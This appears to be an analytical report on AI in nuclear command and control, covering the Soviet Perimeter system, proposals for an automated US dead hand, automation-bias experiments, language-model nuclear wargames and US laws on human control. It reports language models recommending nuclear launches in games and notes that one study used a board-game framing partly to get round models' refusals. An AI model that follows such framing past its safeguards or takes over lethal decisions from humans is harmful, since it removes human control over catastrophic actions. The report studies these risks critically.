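STRATCOM's commanders present speed as a benefit of AI. Cotton hoped to give a president options in minutes instead of hours, and GovCIO Media reports that Correll wants AI for "decision and warfighting advantage". A commander can gain an advantage over an opponent by acting sooner as well as by having more time to think.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) lists longer decision time among the possible benefits of AI and shorter decision time among its dangers. The study, which the research organisation CNA produced for the State Department, draws on earlier research and two expert workshops, not on measurements of a working system. AI could have either effect because a tool that shortens one step doesn't determine how people will use the time it saves.

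The benefit is clearest if the president spends the extra minutes deliberating. Durkalec and colleagues expect that leaders with more time would usually consult more widely. Five minutes might be enough to call the other government or ask a radar crew to repeat a check. But the staff might instead use those minutes to prepare and present more options, leaving the president with no more time to decide.

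Durkalec and colleagues expect militaries to keep relying on pre-planned operations even when they can plan at short notice, because the weapons, aircraft and refuelling tankers for a strike have to be available. Software that can write a new plan in two minutes does not shorten the time needed to move a tanker into position.

An opponent can cancel the time gained from faster assessment by deploying missiles that arrive sooner. Replacing a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive with one that takes 15 would remove three times as much time as the faster assessment in the table saved. Lowther and McGiffin discuss the United States doing this to Russia and China by placing missiles near their borders or coasts. The aim would be to make both sides so vulnerable that they agreed to arms control, but Russia or China might move its own missiles closer instead.

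The time AI saves can also create pressure to act on earlier, weaker warning. If AI detected launch preparations, leaders might have hours instead of minutes to decide, but the same activity could be an exercise. Lowther and McGiffin describe a policy in which the US would improve its surveillance and strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. They call the policy "antithetical to American values", but suggest that it might be preferable to the destruction of the country. Under such a policy, an ambiguous report about missile crews could lead the US to start a war that would not have begun if it had waited for warning of an actual launch.

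Earlier information can be valuable when nobody has to act on it immediately. O'Brien cites the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that US intelligence photographed in 1962, first at a nuclear storage site and later in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the crisis, US military leaders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software might have made the connection in time. That knowledge could have discouraged an invasion, although it could also have persuaded some officials to bomb sooner.

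AI could give leaders more time to decide, but public evidence does not show that it has. Even on favourable assumptions, faster assessment adds minutes, whereas riding out an attack before retaliating could add hours or days.

### When automated systems react to each other

Speed creates another problem if opposing countries automate their responses. Suppose one country's software detects that its rival has moved some bombers, and recommends sending mobile launchers out of their garrisons. The rival's software detects the launchers and recommends a higher alert, which the first country's software classifies as a new threat. Each program follows its rules correctly. If officers on each side spent two hours checking every recommendation, six steps would take 12 hours, leaving time for a telephone call, but they would take only six minutes if the officers approved each one in a minute.

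The best-known evidence for this kind of spiral comes from finance. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, though the market later recovered. The crash shows that interacting programs can do damage faster than people can respond. However, trading programs buy and sell on their own, whereas in the US nuclear system people decide whether to launch after a warning.

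Schwartz and Horowitz also mention the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which automated flight-control software failed. Those accidents are evidence about automation errors in general, not about how rival systems react to each other. McDonnell and colleagues warn that AI systems within a single military network could also interact in unpredictable ways, but this is an expert judgement that is not based on an observed nuclear crisis.

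### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee Soviet retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union first tested it in 1984. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

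According to the 2024 War on the Rocks article, Perimeter would then launch missiles that transmitted authorisation codes to the remaining nuclear forces, which would fire at the United States. This allowed an order to get through even if an attack had destroyed the normal communication lines.

Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic. Blair (1993) wrote of Russia's "automatic launching", while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) calls the system semiautomated. Lowther and McGiffin quote David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which describes it as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Some of these descriptions are compatible, since an officer might make the final decision and machines do everything after that. But the risk of a mistake depends heavily on whether the officer could refuse and how much information he would have.

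Perimeter's current condition is also uncertain. Lowther and McGiffin report that Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, has described it as improved and functioning. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. They classify the original system as rule-based, so it is not an example of modern AI controlling nuclear weapons.

Perimeter could have made an early launch less likely, because Soviet leaders who were confident of retaliation after their deaths had less reason to act on a doubtful warning. But an activated system would add a risk of mistaken retaliation, since a nuclear explosion and a broken communication link might not mean that a US attack had killed the leadership. Perimeter could deter an attack on the leadership only if the United States knew the system existed. Lowther and McGiffin say that once US officials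 learned of it, they used nuclear doctrine to signal that they would not target Soviet leaders directly.

The United States used less automation to deal with the same problem. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. In 1993 he presumed that these arrangements were still in effect, but his presumption is not evidence of current policy. These conditions for retaliation resemble Perimeter's, but a US commander could consider other information before giving the order.

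### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin suggested that AI could detect an attack, select one of several responses the president had approved in advance, and direct US forces to carry it out. This proposal went further than Perimeter, which only had to establish that an attack had happened and that the leaders were out of contact. The US system would have to judge what kind of attack it was while it was still on its way.

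Their argument was more tentative than its title. They wrote that the United States "may need" such a system and that their main concern was shrinking decision time, not this particular solution. They also acknowledged that AI has many failures and cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program can learn the board game Go.

The 2024 article's proposal was firmer and more detailed. In peacetime, a new president would study a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the response that best matched those earlier choices. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the opponent, in the hope of deterring an attack.

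The system would pass on an assessment only if several algorithms of different designs agreed, and a person would step in if they disagreed. As with missile warning, algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks could still make the same errors. A disagreement would also leave the person less time, because the algorithms would already have used some of the available minutes.

The safety record of US nuclear weapons is weak evidence that a dead hand would be safe. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the United States has had about three dozen nuclear weapons accidents since 1950, and that redundant safety features prevented a nuclear explosion every time. Those features work by making a weapon hard to set off, whereas a system designed to retaliate within minutes has to make a launch easier when its conditions appear to be met.

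O'Brien disputes the claim that new weapons have made automation necessary. He argues that hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ICBMs over long distances, so they would give leaders more warning time. Russia's Poseidon underwater drone could not reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. He accepts that cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington are hard to detect, but says this threat has existed for decades.

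This answers the argument about glide vehicles better than the one about cruise missiles. But AI that speeds up decisions would not help against a cruise missile that no sensor had detected. A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, could still respond after such a missile exploded, and it would not need AI to choose between scenarios.

O'Brien's strongest objection is that the data could be unreliable. An opponent has a strong incentive to feed false information to US sensors before a war, and fighting could destroy satellites and communication links. A Go program always has the position of every piece, but a nuclear command system might be unable to tell an attack on its sensors from the start of a nuclear strike. If designers made it cautious enough to ignore such problems, he doubts that it would do any better than the people it replaced. He wants AI to help people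 decide, but objects to letting it make the decision because nobody can hold a computer accountable.

Manual mode avoids some of these objections because the president still decides. But it could become a step towards automatic mode, since most of the software that automatic mode needs would already be in place. Depp and Scharre warned of such "creeping automation" in nuclear operations generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024). The public record does not show that the United States has adopted either version of the proposal.

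### Would an automated threat be more convincing?

Supporters of a dead hand assume that opponents would take it seriously. A leader who expects devastating retaliation has good reason not to carry out a nuclear threat, and the opponent knows this. A computer programmed to launch would do so without considering the consequences. Strategists compare the idea to the game of chicken, in which one driver can force the other to swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

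Perimeter had a defensive purpose, but War on the Rocks has also raised the possibility of using automation for aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which President Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version he kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected such an attack. Participants who read the AI version were also told that British and US intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

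The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the other one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacked | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for a NATO attack | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
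| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the two public studies, each participant read only one version. Each MP read both versions in random order, which makes a small sample more informative. The 2023 text stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence for the later studies because a real system might allow someone to override the computer.

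The automated threat did not make most people want to give in. In the 2023 study, strong opposition to a NATO attack rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent, but between 42 and 47 per cent of each group still supported an attack. Among the MPs, a nine-point fall amounts to about ten people.

The MPs' answers are also puzzling, because they became less willing to attack even though they did not think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The experiment did not test either explanation.

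*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the MPs first read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, and on average put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent. An explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised the average to 38.5 per cent, and automating the threat raised it only to 39.1 per cent. For these MPs, making the threat explicit increased its credibility far more than automating it did.

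These results provide limited support for an American dead hand. The participants were responding to a threat meant to protect an invasion, and such a threat is harder to believe than a promise to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Automation may add less credibility when the threat is already credible, as it is for a country with submarines at sea. A real opponent would also have to decide whether the system was switched on, a doubt the survey removed.

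Any gain in deterrence would have to outweigh the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose an automatic system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake on any given day. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 3 per cent. If the chance of a deliberate attack during that crisis were 2 per cent without the system, switching it on would make nuclear war more likely even if it deterred every such attack.

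## Experiments on how people and language models decide in a crisis

STRATCOM's commanders have described decision-support tools that, unlike a dead hand, would leave a person to accept or reject the software's recommendations. How much protection that person provides depends on how people treat a machine's advice and how good the advice is. Researchers have studied both, but in separate experiments.

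### How people use a machine's advice

People can make two opposite mistakes with a machine's advice. Automation bias leads them to accept an output they should have checked, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Both have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, partly because the system's automatic identification failed and crews relied on the automatic settings by habit. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

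Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right, so even the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about half the time.

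Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised that share by less than two percentage points. Experience with AI had a larger but uneven effect, which the table shows for advice from the algorithm.

| Background in AI | Chance of changing the answer, lowest level | Peak, at a middling level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
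| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (using AI, programming) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding of a subject. If the pattern holds in the armed forces, a short introductory course could make staff more likely to rely on AI than no course would.

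However, changing an answer is not always a mistake, because someone who is guessing has little reason to ignore an adviser. In five practice rounds without time pressure, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. Participants who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent of the time for those who got none right.

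### Future officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

The cadets switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). Both trial totals include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and experience with AI.

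The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate, so the cadets were trusting a label, although Kahn and colleagues see their response as well-calibrated trust. A misleading label on a real military system could affect them in the same way.

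Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment cannot establish that. West Point selects its students, and the cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it may cover all the AI advice in the easier rounds, including advice that agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting the advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

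Identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging a nuclear warning or comparing strike options. Neither experiment tested serving officers or nuclear crews, whose work differs in ways that suggest the results could understate the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. People might therefore find it especially hard to doubt a missile-warning filter that failed after years of being right.

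The other difference is that the aircraft task could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. An officer would receive no advice to question if the software hid a real missile track or left an option off a president's list.

### Language models as national leaders

The first experiments with language models used simpler games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let models run invented countries and found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more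 aggressive. Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, could change a model's decision.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

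Each turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

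The table counts each model's 14 appearances, with a game against itself counting as two.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. This figure may be too high, because it appears to count every action ranked at or above tactical use, including *threats* of strategic attack, which rank above an actual tactical strike. Gemini chose all-out war in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it in two games, but only because the accident rule escalated the actions it had chosen, which were a final nuclear warning in one game and a large tactical campaign in the other.

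GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when a game had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. A test without deadlines would have made it look restrained. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the stakes may have caused some of the change.

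None of the models chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Payne finds this alarming, but the game's rules help explain it. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would therefore have fallen further behind. Payne did not test people, who might have played the same way under these rules.

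The prompts may also have shaped the models' apparent personalities. Payne compares Gemini to a "madman" who used unpredictability as a tactic, but the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and given to dramatic gestures. Payne replies that the models played both leaders and still behaved differently from one another. That is good evidence that the models differ, but 21 games are too few to measure the differences precisely. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 appearances, but its true rate could still be as high as about 19 per cent, assuming the appearances were independent.

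### A launch with nothing to lose

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed the opponent's ability to retaliate. Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. After nine rounds whose events were fixed in advance, a model chose one action on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). A launch destroyed Beta and won the game at no risk. The instructions told the model that its leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

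Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times. The table shows how often the models launched.

| Model | Losing (English) | Level (English) | Already winning (English) | Already winning (Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
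| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97–100% |

The fourth column is the most informative, because Alpha would have won without a launch. Four models still launched every time, while Claude Opus never did. Translating the prompt into Japanese made some of the more hesitant models more restrained but had little effect on those that nearly always launched.

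A further test with Claude Sonnet varied the language of the model's reasoning separately from that of the prompt. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the bombings of 1945, makes a model more likely to consider victims, but he could not inspect the training data to check.

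In the same test, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs in this situation when it had no instruction about how to reason. Telling it to do all its analysis in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, more than doubled the rate. This sensitivity makes a model's caution hard to measure. It also means that a sentence a software engineer might add to a prompt for convenience could change the model's advice, and probably nobody would think to check it as a change in nuclear policy.

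### The same question asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked shorter questions but far more of them. Two specialists in international relations wrote 76 escalation scenarios based on research about past crises. Eight models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use in each scenario. The researchers made each of the nine nuclear-armed states the decision-maker in turn, ran every prompt five times and shuffled the order of the options. These scenarios, along with others on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, produced about 380,000 answers.

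Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together made up from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Both models come from Chinese companies, so the developer's country does not explain the difference between them.

The models' answers often changed when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this happened on 42 per cent of prompts. An officer who used such a model only once would not know that a second run might produce the opposite advice.

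However, consistency does not make a model safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of those answers. Repeating a question can reveal unstable advice without showing whether stable advice is good.

The models' choices also depended on the country in the prompt. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Countries have different nuclear policies, so this gap is not necessarily prejudice. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those about China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But a planner who asks a model what North Korea would do cannot tell from these tests whether the answer reflects North Korean strategy or just the way English-language writers describe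 the country.

Three models also gave nuclear answers more often when the prompt mentioned a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike. The rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

A model's caution in a crisis did not predict whether it would cooperate elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A buyer who tested a model only on crisis scenarios would not learn how it responds to arms control agreements.

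The options offered affected some answers. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above", and models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14 of those arms control answers, the models proposed cooperating with conditions, while the original options were only to cooperate or refuse. Real advisers often recommend this kind of compromise, so a fixed list of options can make a model look more extreme than it would in conversation.

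### What carries over to a real crisis

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | What the model had to do | What the rules rewarded | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Choose among 30 actions each turn, for up to 40 turns | Acting more forcefully than the opponent | 9 of 14 appearances at the tactical level or above |
| Touchent | Choose once from 0 to 10 | Launching, which always won | 93–100% of runs |
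| Jensen and colleagues | Choose once from five options | Nothing | Less than 2% of escalation answers |

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its decisions would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games, if each decision were independent. The rest probably comes from differences in the rules and prompts. These experiments therefore do not establish a general rate of nuclear use for GPT-5.2, and a headline figure such as 95 per cent does not predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

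Comparisons within one experiment are more useful, because the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. They show that changing the deadline, the language or the country, or even just running the model again, can change its advice. A real crisis would include all these influences. The effects could be larger or smaller outside a game, but a buyer would need a good reason to assume that they would disappear.

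The lack of real stakes affects people and models differently. A person playing a wargame does not feel the fear a real crisis would cause. A language model would not face the consequences in either case, but it may behave differently when told it is playing a game. Touchent used a board-game format partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore show how models behave after the prompt has removed one of their safeguards.

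The results also go out of date quickly. The three experiments appeared between February and August 2026, yet they tested three different versions of Claude Sonnet (4, 4.5 and 4.6). A military version could have its own instructions, documents and safety training, so a test of the public model might not apply to it.

There is no public evidence that any government has used a language model for advice on using nuclear weapons, but such use could be secret. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms control official at the White House, called the way militaries are integrating AI "a well-kept secret".

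### Using models to find escalation paths

A model too erratic to be a good adviser could still be a useful opponent in a wargame. Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help people understand how a conflict might escalate, but he rules out letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. Payne makes a similar case. Models could play thousands of games, far more than experts have time for, and test how a change in forces or alliances might affect a crisis.

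One of Payne's games shows how this could work. With two turns left before a deadline, Claude was close to winning and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Even if GPT-5.2 is nothing like a real leader, the game could prompt a planner to check whether a real war plan assumes that an opponent who has shown restraint so far will remain restrained when close to defeat.

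This use is safer because people can take their time examining a suggested path and can reject it, as analysts could with RAND's automated wargame in the 1980s. Variation between runs becomes an advantage because it produces more paths to examine. As with campaign models, though, planners should not treat the share of games that follow a path as the probability of that path, because the share depends on the scoring rules.

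The evidence that models find paths experts missed is also weak. Payne's results mostly match ideas that strategists have discussed since the 1960s, such as the value of seeming irrational, and the models probably learned those ideas from the strategists' books. In a fair test, experts and models would each list possible paths for the same new scenario, and other experts would judge the combined list without knowing the source of each item. The models would prove useful if they added plausible paths that no expert had listed.

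### A more informative experiment

The largest gap in this research is that neither set of experiments tested how people respond to advice from a real AI. The participants in the aircraft studies did not use one, and nobody received the advice of the language models in the wargames. A better experiment would give a language model's assessments to serving warning officers and nuclear planners and test whether they noticed its mistakes.

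Each participant would work through 20 cases, giving a judgement before and after seeing the model's assessment. Some cases could be disguised versions of past false alarms, such as those of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so that researchers would know the right answer. The model's first 19 assessments would be correct, giving participants time to come to trust them. The last would be wrong, either reporting an attack that was not happening or leaving out a real missile track.

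Researchers would randomly assign participants to see either the model's summary alone or the summary with the original sensor readings. Half of each group would have five minutes per case, and the other half would have an hour. A third group would work without AI so that researchers could test whether the software improves decisions overall, even if it misleads some officers. The main measure would be how often participants accepted the wrong assessment in the final case. Researchers would also record how often participants rejected correct assessments and whether they opened the original data.

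Suppose access to the data reduced the error rate from 18 to 8 per cent, about the difference between the public and the cadets. The experiment would need roughly 175 people in each group, or 525 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that reduction. Recruiting that many nuclear specialists would be difficult, so the first version might have to include officers from related fields.

The researchers would also give the same cases to several language models at least 100 times each, changing the deadline, the country and the language. The models would answer in their own words, with no points for escalation, and reviewers would classify the answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. If the officers disagreed with each other as often as a model's answers changed between runs, inconsistency would be a weaker objection to using the model. Commanders would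 have strong grounds to keep the model out of crisis briefings if its advice changed between runs while the officers mostly agreed.

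## Rules on human control of nuclear decisions

The broadest US commitment to human control of nuclear weapons covers both the information that reaches the president and the launch, but it is a policy statement that any administration can drop. The main provision Congress has enacted covers less, and bills with stricter bans have not become law. None of these measures clearly covers cases where a person gives the order after software has shaped the warning, the summary and the options.

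### US commitments since 2022

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use, ExecutiveGov reported. The word "informing" matters most for AI because it extends the promise to warning, intelligence and advice. A posture review is executive policy, so it does not bind later presidents. The promise also does not specify which actions are "critical" or what the person in the loop has to do.

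In 2023, legislators from both parties proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the American Institute of Physics, it would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control". The House bill had 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors but did not become law. It would have codified only part of the posture review, because it covered the launch but not the information behind the decision. ExecutiveGov described it more broadly, as codifying the review.

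Congress passed weaker language in December 2024, as section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. Under this section, US policy is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how weapons function or how crews check that an order is genuine, or by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive human action is a deliberate step without which a launch cannot go ahead, such as two officers acting together in a missile launch centre.

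Section 1638 is law, but it works as a statement of policy because it uses "should", bans no particular system, and requires no test or report. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the section, presents it more strongly, as ensuring that final authorization "remains firmly under human control". The section is written on the assumption that the president decides, and it calls for human action in carrying out the decision, but it does not cover the advice the president receives beforehand.

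STRATCOM's commanders have also made promises, which have no legal force. In March 2025 Cotton told senators that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", a statement Shanahan quotes. Correll's published opening remarks to the Senate a year later did not mention AI. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reports on his House testimony the same month and covers drone attacks on bombers and missile defence, but not AI. Cotton's testimony therefore remains the clearest public pledge of human control that a STRATCOM commander has made to Congress.

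### The bans proposed in 2026

On 17 March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The secretary of defense could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban.

The bill's wording does not quite match its purpose. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) justifies the ban on the grounds that the *decision* to launch should remain with the commander in chief, but the bill bans AI in the *execution* of a launch, which follows the decision. Read literally, the bill would let software recommend a nuclear strike but might forbid a warhead fuze that used AI to choose the height of the explosion.

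Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would go further by banning the use of AI to target nuclear weapons as well as to launch them, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).

The proposal with the best chance of becoming law is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The wording is based on a bill by two Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on targeting.

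The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Liang describes the House committee's draft as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. The Senate failed to open debate on its version in July, and in mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle the text together with defence spending, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported. If they do not finish before the new Congress meets in January 2027, legislators will have to reintroduce the ban.

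### Policy under the Trump administration

Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he did not plan a formal posture review. He called the declaratory policy from President Trump's first term "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). Declaratory policy is what a government says about when it might use nuclear weapons, not how people control them, so his remark neither renewed nor withdrew the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop.

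In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Saalman (2026) suggests that US policy on human control of nuclear decisions may be changing. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation, and without a new nuclear posture review it is hard to tell how that affects nuclear weapons.

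Two weeks after Colby spoke, another Pentagon official told the House that the department was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead. The review would assess how many weapons the United States needs against both Russia and China, and whether to add weapons for regional wars. Colby and Correll previewed the results on 5 August. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that the review will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes and leave declaratory policy unchanged. Neither it nor the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), published two days after the preview, mentions AI.

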